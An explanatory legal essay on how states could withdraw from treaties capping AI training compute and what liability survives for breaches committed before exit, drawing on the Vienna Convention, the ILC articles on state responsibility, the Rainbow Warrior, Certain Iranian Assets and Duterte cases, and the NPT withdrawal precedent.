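# Withdrawal from agreements that limit AI capabilities, and liability for breaches committed before leaving

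## What the law says when a state leaves a treaty it has broken

A capability-limiting agreement commits states not to build or permit AI systems above a stated limit, usually on the computing power used to train them. As of December 2026, no government has announced a binding one. Treaties of this importance normally let a party withdraw. The treaty then stays in force for the other parties, or ends if there were only two. If the withdrawing state has already broken the limit, the question is whether it remains responsible for that breach. International lawyers treat this as a matter of state responsibility, which means the legal consequences a state bears for breaking an international obligation. In everyday speech this is called liability, and the part that remains after a state withdraws is residual liability.

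Suppose that a group of states makes a treaty in which each agrees not to carry out, or permit on its territory, any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications used in training). Any party may leave on six months' notice. On 1 January, a laboratory in one of these countries, State A, starts a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which it finishes in late May. Over the summer, the other parties notice how much electricity the data centre has used and question A, which does not answer. A gives notice on 1 September. Its withdrawal takes effect on 1 March, when the model is still on the laboratory's servers.

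Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For ordinary language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text, as a rule of thumb. State A's run would fit a model with two trillion parameters and some 42 trillion tokens, since 6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (4.2 × 10¹³) is about 5 × 10²⁶. 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 145 days for this run. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights. At two bytes per parameter, this file would take up about four terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run or modify the model. Modifying it mostly means training it further (post-training), which takes far less compute than the original run. If a treaty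 counts each run separately, post-training the forbidden model could stay under the cap.

### How a state leaves

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 27 January 1980, sets the general rules on leaving treaties. Article 54 allows a party to leave under the treaty's own terms or, at any time, with the consent of all the other parties. State A uses the exit clause. It remains a full party throughout its notice period, from 1 September to 1 March, so a second oversized run in December would be the same kind of breach as the one in the spring.

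If the treaty had no exit clause, Article 56 would apply, and its starting assumption is that nobody may leave. There are exceptions where the parties demonstrably intended to allow withdrawal, or where the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and in either case the leaving state must give at least twelve months' notice. Whether a compute cap is the sort of treaty that implies such a right is anyone's guess. States have nearly always written exit clauses into arms-control treaties, which might show that they think exit normal in this field, or that they think it needs writing down. If A had no right to go, its letter of 1 September would change nothing and the cap would still bind it the following March. For the other parties, legally speaking, an invalid exit is better than a valid one. (A state that leaves or suspends a treaty because of another party's breach, or because circumstances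 have changed, relies on Articles 60 and 62.)

Under Article 43, withdrawal does not release a state from duties it has on other grounds. This would matter a good deal if a second treaty repeated the cap, or if the cap had passed into customary international law, the body of rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as law. No customary rule limits training compute today, so Article 43 does little for the other parties beyond preserving general duties such as the ban on the use of force, which governs what A does with its model whether or not A belongs to the treaty.

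Article 70 contains the main rule. Unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise, withdrawal releases the leaving state from further performance but does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation "created through the execution of the treaty" before the withdrawal. In a treaty with many parties, this applies between the leaving state and each of the others from the day the withdrawal takes effect. Because the treaty can provide otherwise, drafters can replace this default with something stricter by adding a survival clause specifying which duties or claims outlast withdrawal.

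In *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, the American law professor Daniel Joyner applies Article 70 to withdrawal from that treaty. He reports a consensus among the treaty's members, and in the UN Security Council, that a state that has left remains responsible for violations it committed as a member, and he regards this as a plain application of the article. He also concludes from the article that rights acquired by carrying out the treaty survive withdrawal, so a departing state may keep equipment and material it lawfully received as a member, unless a separate agreement requires their return. On this reading, State A could keep any advanced chips that the other parties to the compute treaty had sold it as a benefit of membership.

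A breach is hardly an "execution" of the treaty, so on a literal reading the clause protects A's lawfully bought chips better than it protects the other parties' claims over the unlawful run. "Execution" can also be read broadly, to cover everything that happened while the treaty was in operation, and Joyner seems to read it that way. The choice makes little difference, because under Article 73 the Convention does not prejudge any question arising from the international responsibility of a state. The law of treaties determines whether an obligation exists and until when, but the consequences of breaking it fall under the law of state responsibility. That law applies in the same way to treaty and customary obligations, and the drafters left it to a separate project.

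The Convention has 119 parties, including China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States signed it in 1970 but has not ratified it, and France and India have not signed. It applies only between states that have joined it, so a cap agreed between the United States and China would fall under customary law even though China is a party. This makes little difference for Articles 43 and 70, which lawyers largely accept as custom. The customary status of Article 56 is less certain, especially its requirement of twelve months' notice, which is one more reason to write the terms of exit into the treaty itself.

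### What the breach leaves behind

The standard text on the consequences of a breach is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly elects to set out and develop international law. Courts and governments rely on most of its articles as statements of customary international law, so those articles apply to both the United States and China even though they are not a treaty.

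Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Article 13 adds that the obligation must bind the state at the time of the act. A run that State A starts on 2 March, the day after its exit takes effect, therefore breaches no obligation. But the run of January to May took place while the cap bound A, and no later letter can change the obligations A had at the time.

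Article 14 separates breaches by their duration. A completed breach occurs at the moment of the act, even if its effects continue, while a continuing breach lasts as long as the forbidden situation does. Which kind State A has committed depends on what the treaty prohibits. If the parties promised only not to *train* above the cap, the breach began no later than about 30 January, when the run passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and ended in late May; the weights on the server are an effect of that breach. If they also promised not to *possess* or *operate* a model trained above the cap, A is in breach every day that the file exists until 1 March. The breach ends then because A is no longer bound by the obligation, even though it has not deleted the file.

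Withdrawal limits what the other parties can demand. The duty of cessation, which requires a state to stop a continuing breach, applies only while the obligation is in force. Under a ban on possession, the other parties can require A to delete or lock away the weights throughout the notice period, but they lose that claim on 1 March. A state responsible for a breach may also have to give assurances that it will not repeat it, but these make little sense once the state is free to train what it likes.

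A state that leaves the treaty must still make reparation for its earlier breach. Reparation takes three forms, alone or in combination. One is restitution, which means restoring the situation that existed before the breach. For State A, that would most naturally mean destroying the weights and every copy. Deletion can therefore count as cessation before the exit and as restitution after it. The difference matters because restitution, unlike cessation, is subject to the limits in Article 35: it must be materially possible, and the burden on the wrongdoer must not be out of all proportion to the benefit of getting restitution rather than money. State A will argue that deleting the model would achieve nothing, because it could now lawfully train an identical one. The others can answer that A would need another five months and would have to pay for the run again, and that this is the lead they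 gave up by keeping to the cap.

Compensation covers damage that restitution does not repair and that can be valued in money, which can include lost profits. A laboratory in a complying state that lost customers to A's model might be able to put a figure on its lost profits. Lost military or strategic standing has no market price, though the other governments would probably mind it most. Satisfaction covers injury that neither restitution nor compensation can repair, and takes the form of an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret, an apology or something similar.

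To claim as an injured state under a treaty with many parties, a state normally has to show that the breach specially affected it. Article 42 makes an exception where a breach radically changes the position of all the other parties with respect to their own further performance. The Commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example, because each party holds back on condition that the others do. A compute cap has the same structure, so every remaining party could claim as an injured state in its own right. A party can lose its claim, though, by waiving it or by letting the matter rest in a way that amounts to acceptance (Article 45). A government that answers A's notice only by expressing regret therefore risks losing its claims, and would do better to reserve them in the same letter.

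If A refuses, the injured states may take countermeasures. These are acts that would ordinarily break an obligation towards A, such as suspending a trade concession or a technology-sharing treaty, but are lawful when used to make A meet its own duties. They remain available after the exit if A still owes reparation. Countermeasures may not involve force, so the injured states may not bomb the data centre. They must also be proportionate and as far as possible reversible. The injured state must first call on A to comply and, except for urgent measures, offer to negotiate. Once the breach is over and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, countermeasures must stop unless A obstructs the proceedings in bad faith. Training an equally large model in reply would not qualify as a countermeasure, because after 1 March the remaining parties owe compliance with the cap only to one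 another, and a state that exceeded it would wrong its own partners. If no treaty requires a state to sell chips to A, it can refuse without justifying the refusal as a countermeasure, because refusing breaks no obligation.

### When a private company did the training

All this assumes that the run counts as an act of State A. Most of the laboratories able to train at such a scale are private companies, and a state is not generally responsible for private conduct. It is responsible for its own organs, such as a defence ministry's research institute (Article 4), and for bodies that exercise governmental authority under its law (Article 5). Under Article 8 it is also responsible for private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, so a state that commissions the oversized run from a company is responsible for it. On the Commission's reading, owning shares in the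 company or having founded it is not enough; the state must have directed or controlled the conduct in question. Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. This could apply to State A if its government knew nothing of the run in January but took over the model in June and defended the run as a national programme.

The most likely case falls between these, with a company going ahead on its own while officials ignore the run or fail to check for it. The company's conduct then cannot be attributed to the state, so whether the state is in breach depends on the treaty's wording. If the parties promised only that *they* would not train above the cap, State A has arguably breached nothing. In the scenario, each party also promises not to *permit* such runs on its territory, and the government's inaction breaches that clause.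 State A may still dispute how much vigilance "not permit" requires, arguing that it had a licensing law and that the company lied to its inspectors. Drafters can close that gap by requiring each state to *ensure* that no such run occurs, which puts the risk of a deceitful company on the state where it is located.

### What survives, and what it may be worth

Leaving the treaty does not cure the breach. State A still owes reparation on 2 March for what happened in the spring, just as it did on 28 February, but it no longer has to comply with the cap. The other parties may well feel that they have lost the more useful of their rights, since compliance was what they originally wanted from A.

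Joyner is pessimistic about whether that half is worth anything. One would first have to establish that the departed state had broken the treaty. His example suggests this can be hard, because the inspection agreement attached to the nuclear treaty lapses when the state's membership ends. He also thinks it would be difficult to identify the injured states or to say what reparation could usefully consist of. His doubt about the injured states seems overdone, given the Commission's rule for disarmament treaties, but his doubt about reparation is much better founded. Joyner agrees with another lawyer, Matthew Happold, who wrote of the law of state responsibility in this field that "although applicable in theory, in practice it has little relevance". A claim can also go unheard for years, because international courts can decide a dispute only if the states concerned have consented to their jurisdiction.

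### Commitments in place in December 2026

No state can be in State A's position yet. The two leading AI powers have only agreed to talk. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Trump told reporters at the time that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. The two governments had also not settled what would trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that both would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

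Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that they had agreed a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not military limits, as the Czech news site Centrum.cz observed in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI that day but did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from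 US-China AI safety talks* that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The military understanding can have legal force even though it is oral. The Vienna Convention covers only written treaties, but Article 3 preserves whatever force unwritten agreements have, and in 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to public statements that it would end its atmospheric nuclear tests. The test is whether a state intended to bind itself legally, and the signs here suggest that the two governments did not. One government's minister described the understanding on television, the other government's account left it out, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In any case, the understanding limits only how armies use AI, not what anyone may train.

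In the United States, the main instrument is the accord that the White House reached in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It centres on independent audits and internal controls, and was labelled "morally binding", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 3 December, officials and the companies set deadlines, which CNA listed in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same January date. The news outlet Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called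 the accord nonbinding.

Companies have also made promises on their own. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its safety policy's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. More recently, Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. On 30 November OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed "evolving limits" on how capable AI may become relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each new threshold. It would measure the thresholds chiefly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, rather than by training compute. This is a proposal to other laboratories and gives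 them no obligations to OpenAI.

A government or company that abandons voluntary commitments incurs no state responsibility. Article 2 of the Commission's articles requires an international obligation, and a text that its makers intend as voluntary creates none. It also requires an act of a state, which a company's change of policy is not, unless one of the rules on attribution applies. Domestic law may still apply, for example where a company has misled customers or investors about its safety practices, but such a case would be between the company and a domestic regulator or claimant. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, international law required no notice period, and no foreign government acquired a claim against the United States.

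## Three court cases on breaches of obligations that had since ended

No court has ruled on a compute cap. If State A's treaty partners sued it, the judges would have to reason from older cases in which a state's obligation had ended before the court ruled on the breach. The three closest cases are an arbitration over two French secret agents on a Pacific island, a claim by Iran over money in the United States, and the prosecution of Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines.

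### The French agents on Hao

In July 1985 agents of the French foreign intelligence service blew up the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship moored in Auckland, and a Dutch man drowned. New Zealand caught two of the agents, Major Alain Mafart and Captain Dominique Prieur, and a court there sentenced them to ten years in prison. France wanted them back, and the two governments asked the UN Secretary-General to settle the dispute. In July 1986 he ruled that France should apologise and pay New Zealand US$7 million. New Zealand was to hand the agents to the French military, which would keep them for three years at a base on Hao, an isolated island in French Polynesia. They could not leave for any reason unless both governments agreed. The arbitral award, published as the United Nations' *Case concerning the difference between New Zealand and France* (1990), records that the two states made agreements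 on these terms three days after the ruling.

The three years began on 22 July 1986. In December 1987 France flew Mafart to Paris for medical treatment without New Zealand's consent, and never sent him back. In May 1988 it brought home Prieur, who was pregnant and whose father was dying, again without consent, and she stayed in France. New Zealand asked for arbitration that September, seeking an order returning both agents to Hao for the rest of their three years.

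France relied mainly on distress, a defence for officials who have no other reasonable way of saving the lives of people in their care. Two of the three arbitrators accepted the defence for Mafart's departure, which they regarded as a medical emergency. But the defence lasts only as long as the emergency does. The emergency was over by 12 February 1988, and from that day France was in breach for not sending him back. Prieur's departure was a breach from the start, because France had flown her out without trying in good faith to get New Zealand's agreement.

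The tribunal classed the failure to return the agents as a continuing breach, and then had to decide when the breach had ended. New Zealand argued that time spent in Paris did not count towards the three years, so Mafart still had to spend about nineteen months on the island and Prieur about fourteen. The majority instead read the agreement as setting one fixed period, which ended on 22 July 1989 wherever the agents were. Sir Kenneth Keith, the arbitrator New Zealand had appointed, dissented.

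After that the tribunal could not order the agents' return. It held that it could order a state to stop a wrongful act only if the act was still going on and the rule it violated was still in force on the day of the order. New Zealand had called its request restitution, but the tribunal treated it as a request for cessation. Returning the agents would have meant performing an obligation that had expired.

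The tribunal declared France in breach and treated that public condemnation as satisfaction for the legal and moral damage to New Zealand. New Zealand had not asked for money, even as a fallback. The arbitrators said they could have awarded it, because a state can claim money for an injury to its rights and dignity even without material loss. They recommended a fund to promote friendly relations between the two peoples, with France contributing an initial US$2 million.

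New Zealand was denied the order it sought partly because the agents' three-year term ended before the tribunal ruled. It had requested arbitration ten months before that, but the two governments did not agree on the tribunal's procedure until February 1989. France filed its last written pleading on 27 July, five days after the term ended, and the award came nineteen months after New Zealand's request.

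State A's partners would have even less time. Under a ban on possession, their claim to have the weights deleted lasts only until A's six-month notice period ends, and a tribunal as slow as the one in the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration would not rule by then. Drafters could help them by adding a rule, absent from the Hao agreement, that the notice period does not run while a party is in breach. A would then leave six months after dealing with the weights, however early it had given notice. A government might well refuse to sign this, objecting that rivals could trap it in the treaty by alleging one breach after another. The rule would probably need an independent body to certify when a breach begins and ends.

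The treatment of Mafart's illness also bears on A. Even if A had started its run in response to a sudden attack on its power grid and could show a valid emergency defence, it would have to return to compliance once the danger had passed. The defence would not excuse keeping a model for commercial use afterwards.

The award gives the other parties a legal argument for payment but not much of a precedent for the amount. The tribunal accepted that an injury without a price can still justify payment, which would help them claim for lost strategic standing. But the contribution it recommended, US$2 million, was tiny by the standards of AI. If a chip costs two dollars an hour to rent, State A's run of 145 days on 100,000 chips cost about $700 million, and the contribution would be about 0.3% of that.

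### Iran's claim under a treaty that the United States ended

France's obligation expired on its own. In *Certain Iranian Assets*, a case before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the state that had broken the treaty also ended it, so this case is closer to State A's situation.

Iran and the United States signed a Treaty of Amity in 1955. It protected each country's companies in the other and allowed either government to bring disputes about the treaty to the ICJ. The treaty remained in force after the Iranian revolution of 1979 and the break in diplomatic relations that followed. From the 1990s onwards, the United States changed its law so that victims of terrorism could sue Iran in American courts and collect from the assets of Iranian state companies. Iran challenged these measures at the ICJ on 14 June 2016, according to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 30 March 2023* (2023).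 On 3 October 2018, while the case was pending, the United States gave notice to end the treaty. The court had that day ordered the United States to lift some sanctions affecting humanitarian goods, in another case Iran had brought under the treaty. The treaty ended a year later.

The case continued despite this, because the ICJ judges its jurisdiction as of the day a state files its claim, and the treaty was in force on that day. When the court ruled on preliminary objections in 2019, neither government disputed that or claimed that the later notice mattered. The principle goes back to the *Nottebohm* judgment of 1953. Guatemala's acceptance of the court's jurisdiction had expired a few weeks after Liechtenstein sued it, and the court held that the expiry could not remove jurisdiction the court already had.

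Iran lost a large part of its claim for a reason unrelated to the American withdrawal from the treaty. The judges declined, by ten votes to five, to rule on the treatment of Bank Markazi, Iran's central bank, according to the ICJ's *The Court delivers its Judgment on the merits of the case* (2023). The treaty protected companies, and the majority did not think the bank was acting as one. As a result, Iran could not recover nearly $1.75 billion of the bank's assets, as Just Security's *After ICJ’s Certain Iranian Assets Judgment* explained. The court did find that the United States had violated the treaty in its treatment of Iranian companies.

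Iran also asked the court to order the United States to stop. The court refused in a few lines, which USIP's *U.N. Court Rejects Iran's Case to Unfreeze Assets* reproduces. It reasoned that the duty to cease a wrongful act "exists only if the violated obligation is still in force", and the treaty was no longer in force. The court made no exception for the fact that the United States had itself ended the treaty during the case.

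The United States had lawfully used an exit clause to which both states had agreed, though one might object that nobody should profit from their own wrong. State A could do the same, and argue about procedure until the demand for deletion lapsed. Keeping the model until then may add to what State A owes afterwards, but that is the only consequence it would face under the law of cessation.

The duty to compensate did survive. The court held that the United States owed Iran compensation for the injury its violations had caused, and that the finding of wrongful conduct was sufficient satisfaction. The Business Standard's *World court rules US illegally froze some Iranian assets* reported that the two governments had 24 months to agree on a sum, and that the court would hold new proceedings if they did not. Impunity Watch's *ICJ Case Regarding Illegal Freezing of Iranian Assets Remains Open*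 reported before the deadline that they had not reached any agreement. Since 30 March 2025, either government has been entitled to ask the court to set the amount.

The judgment left every question of amount to that later stage. One such question would matter a great deal to State A's partners, namely whether they get compensation only for losses up to 1 March or also for what they lose afterwards because A already has the model. In principle, later losses ought to count, because damage caused by an earlier breach is still damage after the treaty ends. A would answer that it could lawfully have started an identical run on 2 March and finished it around 25 July. On that argument, the breach gave A a lead of about fourteen months, from late May of one year to late July of the next, and A is liable only for what the others lost through that lead. The others could reply that A would never have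 paid for the run without the customers it had gained by breaking the cap. I see no obvious way for a court to choose between these arguments without much better evidence about the AI market than it is likely to have.

Claimants may also wait a long time for less than they asked. In 2005 the ICJ found Uganda responsible for damage its forces had done in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and left the two states to negotiate the compensation. They failed to agree, and in 2022 the court set it at $325 million. The Congo had claimed more than $11 billion. If a state refuses to pay, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, but the council's permanent members can veto any action. The United States did so in 1986, after losing a case brought by Nicaragua. Both of the leading AI powers are permanent members, so under a compute cap that included them, this problem would arise in the disputes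 that matter most.

### Starting a case before the exit takes effect

Iran had filed long before the United States gave notice. State A's partners would have to act faster, because they learn of the run in the summer and receive A's notice on 1 September. They would still be in time if the treaty gives a court jurisdiction and they file before 1 March.

On 27 November 2012 Colombia gave one year's notice that it was leaving the Pact of Bogotá, a regional treaty that gives the ICJ jurisdiction over disputes between its members. Nicaragua sued on 26 November 2013, the last day before Colombia's withdrawal took effect. Colombia argued that its notice had blocked new cases from the moment it was sent, but in 2016 the court rejected this and went on to hear the claim. A's partners could therefore spend most of the six months negotiating and still file in February. If they filed on 2 March, after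 the treaty's disputes clause had lapsed for A, the court would normally have no jurisdiction, even though A would still owe reparation.

They would probably have no other court to try. A state can accept the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes in general, but the United States ended its general acceptance in the 1980s and China has none in force. The ICJ could hear a claim against either over a compute cap only if the treaty or a separate agreement gave it jurisdiction.

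In the *Rainbow Warrior* settlement, France and New Zealand put their arbitration clause in a separate agreement, which covered disputes about the other two. The end of the three years on Hao therefore did not affect the tribunal's power to rule on those disputes. Neither side could block arbitration by staying away, because the UN Secretary-General would appoint an arbitrator if a government failed to do so in time, and a chairman if the two governments could not agree on one. The parties to a compute cap could copy this arrangement and give the arbitration agreement a much longer notice period than the cap. State A could then leave the cap in six months but would remain answerable before the tribunal for several years.

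Filing in time would not guarantee a judgment in time, but the ICJ can quickly issue provisional measures, which are binding interim orders that protect the disputed rights until it gives judgment. In the humanitarian sanctions case, it issued them 79 days after Iran applied. That would fit within A's notice period, and the court might order A not to copy the weights or run the model. It is doubtful that such an order could still bind A after 1 March, because the right it protected would have ended. An order to preserve the training logs and a record of where copies of the weights are should have a better chance of lasting, because the other parties would need that evidence for their compensation claim, which survives.

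### The Philippines and matters "under consideration"

In the disputes over Hao and the Iranian assets, everyone knew of the alleged breach while the obligation was in force. The Philippine case concerns a state that left when an inquiry had barely begun.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals, and its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, leaves the responsibility of states to general international law. The Philippines is not a defendant in Duterte's case and owes nothing if he is convicted, so the case is not a precedent for a claim against State A. It is relevant because the judges had to interpret a survival clause, and a compute treaty could easily contain a similar one.

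Under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, a withdrawal takes effect one year after the state gives notice. Article 127(2) preserves the obligations that arose while the state was a party, including any money it owes. The state must continue to cooperate with investigations and proceedings that began before it left. Withdrawal also must not affect the continued consideration of "any matter which was already under consideration by the Court" before the withdrawal took effect, and the case against Duterte depends on the quoted phrase.

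The Philippines became a party on 1 November 2011. On 8 February 2018 the ICC's prosecutor announced a preliminary examination of killings in Duterte's "war on drugs". The prosecutor uses such an examination to decide whether to seek a full investigation. Duterte's government gave notice of withdrawal 37 days later, and the withdrawal took effect on 17 March 2019. The prosecutor did not ask for permission to open a full investigation until 24 May 2021, and the judges granted it that September. The Philippines, under a new president, surrendered Duterte to the court on 12 March 2025. His lawyers argued that the judges had authorised the investigation two and a half years too late.

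A chamber of three judges unanimously rejected this on 23 October 2025 (De Guzman, 2025, *ICC affirms jurisdiction over Duterte case*). Duterte appealed. On 22 April 2026, the five appeal judges ruled against him, although they agreed with his lawyers on an important point (ICC, 2026, *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte*).

All five judges held that, for an investigation opened by the prosecutor, a country with the necessary link to the crime has to be a party when the court *exercises* its jurisdiction, and that having been a party when the crime took place is not enough. They relied on the present tense in Article 12, which requires that the relevant states "are Parties to this Statute". They thought it unlikely that the tense was a drafting convenience or an oversight, as the prosecution had suggested it might be, because the negotiators had fought so hard over that article.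 They added that a right to leave would mean little if the court could keep exercising jurisdiction over a former member indefinitely.

In 2017 ICC judges had suggested the opposite about Burundi, writing that the court could act without any time limit on crimes committed while Burundi was a member. The appeal judges treated that case as different because judges had authorised the Burundi investigation before the country's exit took effect.

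After Burundi and the Philippines, whether the court can still hear a case once a state has withdrawn depends mostly on the exception in Article 127(2). The five judges divided on what it covers. Duterte's lawyers argued that a preliminary examination was too informal to be a "matter under consideration". They noted that the prosecutor can open one at will without announcing it, and that the French text uses the narrower word *affaires*. Four judges disagreed. They reasoned that the Rome Statute itself provides for preliminary examinations and that the prosecutor must complete one before asking for a full investigation, so the two are parts of a single procedure. The prosecutor had also announced this examination publicly before the Philippines gave notice of withdrawal. The majority read "the Court" to include the prosecutor's office. Where the language versions differed, it chose the reading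 that best served the treaty's purpose of ending impunity for the worst crimes.

The majority was also concerned that, under a narrower rule, a government that learned of an examination could give notice of withdrawal and hope that the one-year notice period would end before the prosecutor was ready. The lower chamber had found a direct relationship between the February 2018 announcement of the examination and the Philippine decision to leave.

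*Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze* (2026) argues that a matter comes under consideration only when judges authorise an investigation. He considered a year enough for the prosecutor to finish an examination and for judges to rule on the request for authorisation. If the prosecutor can use an examination to keep a case open, he wrote, the court could begin exercising its jurisdiction over a former member at any later time, and the right to leave would lose its meaning.

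I find the majority more convincing on how governments behave, but the dissent raises a real problem. The examination in this case lasted 39 months, and the majority set no limit on how long one may take. A prosecutor who expects a government to leave could open examinations just to keep the option of bringing a case. The majority emphasized a public announcement and actual procedural steps, which gives some protection against this, but it did not say how much activity is enough.

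The next day a lower chamber confirmed all charges against Duterte, again unanimously, according to JURIST's *ICC confirms charges against Philippines ex-president Duterte*. His trial was due to begin on 30 November 2026, according to Gulf Times' *The ICC and its jurisdiction* (2026). By 1 December his lawyer had told the judges that the ICC had "supplanted" the jurisdiction of the Philippines, as quoted in CNA's *Duterte's lawyer tells ICC his case should be tossed out* (2026).

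### A training run discovered after the exit

Suppose that State A's treaty has a compliance commission and a survival clause that copies only the phrase about matters already under consideration. Unlike in the original scenario, nobody notices the electricity use. In April, a month after A's exit, an engineer leaks the logs of the previous year's run. The run was a breach when it took place, but the clause gives the commission no power to take it up because the commission was not considering it on 1 March. On the ICC's reasoning, this would be so even though A was a party at the time of the run.

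A's responsibility would normally survive anyway. But A could argue that a clause preserving only pending matters displaces the default rule in Article 70 of the Vienna Convention and ends A's responsibility for everything else. This argument seems weak to me, since a clause about the commission's work need not affect the underlying responsibility. A careful drafter would still rule it out, as the Rome Statute does by separately preserving all obligations that arose during membership.

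In the original scenario, the other parties do notice and question A over the summer, but that still might not be enough. Letters between governments may not count as "consideration" by the commission, and a tribunal that followed the dissent might require a formal decision to investigate. The safe course would be for the other parties to refer the matter to the commission publicly and in writing before 1 March, and to get it to take some recorded step. They should also describe the matter broadly. If they refer only the run that ended in May, A can say that a second run, discovered later, is a different matter. Referring all of A's large-scale training since it joined would make that argument harder.

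A treaty between the United States and China would presumably have English and Chinese texts of equal authority. In the Duterte case, the lower chamber accepted that the Chinese version of the survival clause might support a narrower reading than the English one. The ICC could rely on the treaty's purpose of ending impunity. But the preamble to a treaty capping compute might cite both safety and technological progress, in which case the treaty's purpose would give a tribunal little help in choosing between readings.

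A better clause would make liability depend on when the breach took place, regardless of when an investigation began. Under Article 58 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, leaving does not release a state from its obligations over acts committed before the exit took effect. Russia ceased to be a party on 16 September 2022, but the European Court of Human Rights has continued to rule on Russian conduct up to that date, and it accepts complaints lodged afterwards. For State A, such a clause would cover the leaked logs in April. It would need a time limit, or A might face claims for decades, but evidence of a secret run may emerge slowly, so five years from the exit would be more useful than one.

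The clause would also have to deal with evidence, because A's duty to admit inspectors ends with its membership. The treaty could require every party to deposit its training records with the commission while it is still a member, encrypted if necessary. The commission could then check the engineer's logs against those records, even if A refused to answer.

Even a well-drafted clause cannot make a former member comply. Russia passed a law in 2022 that bars it from carrying out the European court's later judgments. The ICC has custody of Duterte because a later Philippine government chose to hand him over, although Philippine officials still disputed the court's jurisdiction. A claim against State A might likewise have to wait for a change of government, and by then the model could be several generations out of date.

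## North Korea, Iran and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea is the only state that has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and it left after inspectors had caught it hiding nuclear work. Its exit is the closest arms-control precedent for State A's. The treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards under its own agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards are the accounting rules and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Iran is still a member, but its lawmakers have submitted bills to leave, and in September 2026 the IAEA reported it to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards agreement.

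### What Article X requires

Article X lets a member withdraw if it "decides" that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give all other members and the Security Council three months' notice and state what those events are.

Joyner reads the Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause as letting the departing state judge its own reasons, which other governments may criticise but cannot overrule. He accepts one limit, the general duty to perform treaties in good faith, which rules out leaving on a mere pretext. That limit has had little effect on withdrawals from arms-control treaties. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under an almost identical clause, it cited changes in the world rather than any particular event, and no government, including Russia's, objected that this was not enough.

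Joyner adopts the Japanese lawyer Masahiko Asada's view that the notice rules are duties that accompany withdrawal, not conditions for it. A state that fails to notify every member, or explains its reasons badly, still leaves the treaty, but it has breached the treaty and owes some form of reparation, "though in theory". Asada compares this to the rule that a state using force in self-defence must report to the Security Council. States often fail to report, and nobody concludes that they were not defending themselves. If State A's treaty had a clause like Article X, an inadequate notice on 1 September would be a second, smaller breach after the one in the spring, but A would still leave the treaty.

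### North Korea's two notices

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, a bomb material, on a single occasion in 1990. Samples that IAEA inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear complex suggested several rounds of separation over a number of years, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it admitted. The agency asked to visit two undeclared sites that it suspected of holding waste from this work, and North Korea refused. In February 1993, the IAEA's board called for a special inspection of both sites.

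North Korea gave notice of withdrawal the next month. In *NPT Withdrawal*, Bunn and Rhinelander, two American lawyers who had worked on arms-control treaties for their government, describe the two extraordinary events it cited as grounds. These were a military exercise by the United States and South Korea, and the board's call for the inspection, which North Korea claimed rested on intelligence that the Americans had fabricated. North Korea used the investigation of its breach as a reason for leaving. State A could do the same with the other parties' questions about its data centre, and on Joyner's reading the duty of good faith would be the only obstacle.

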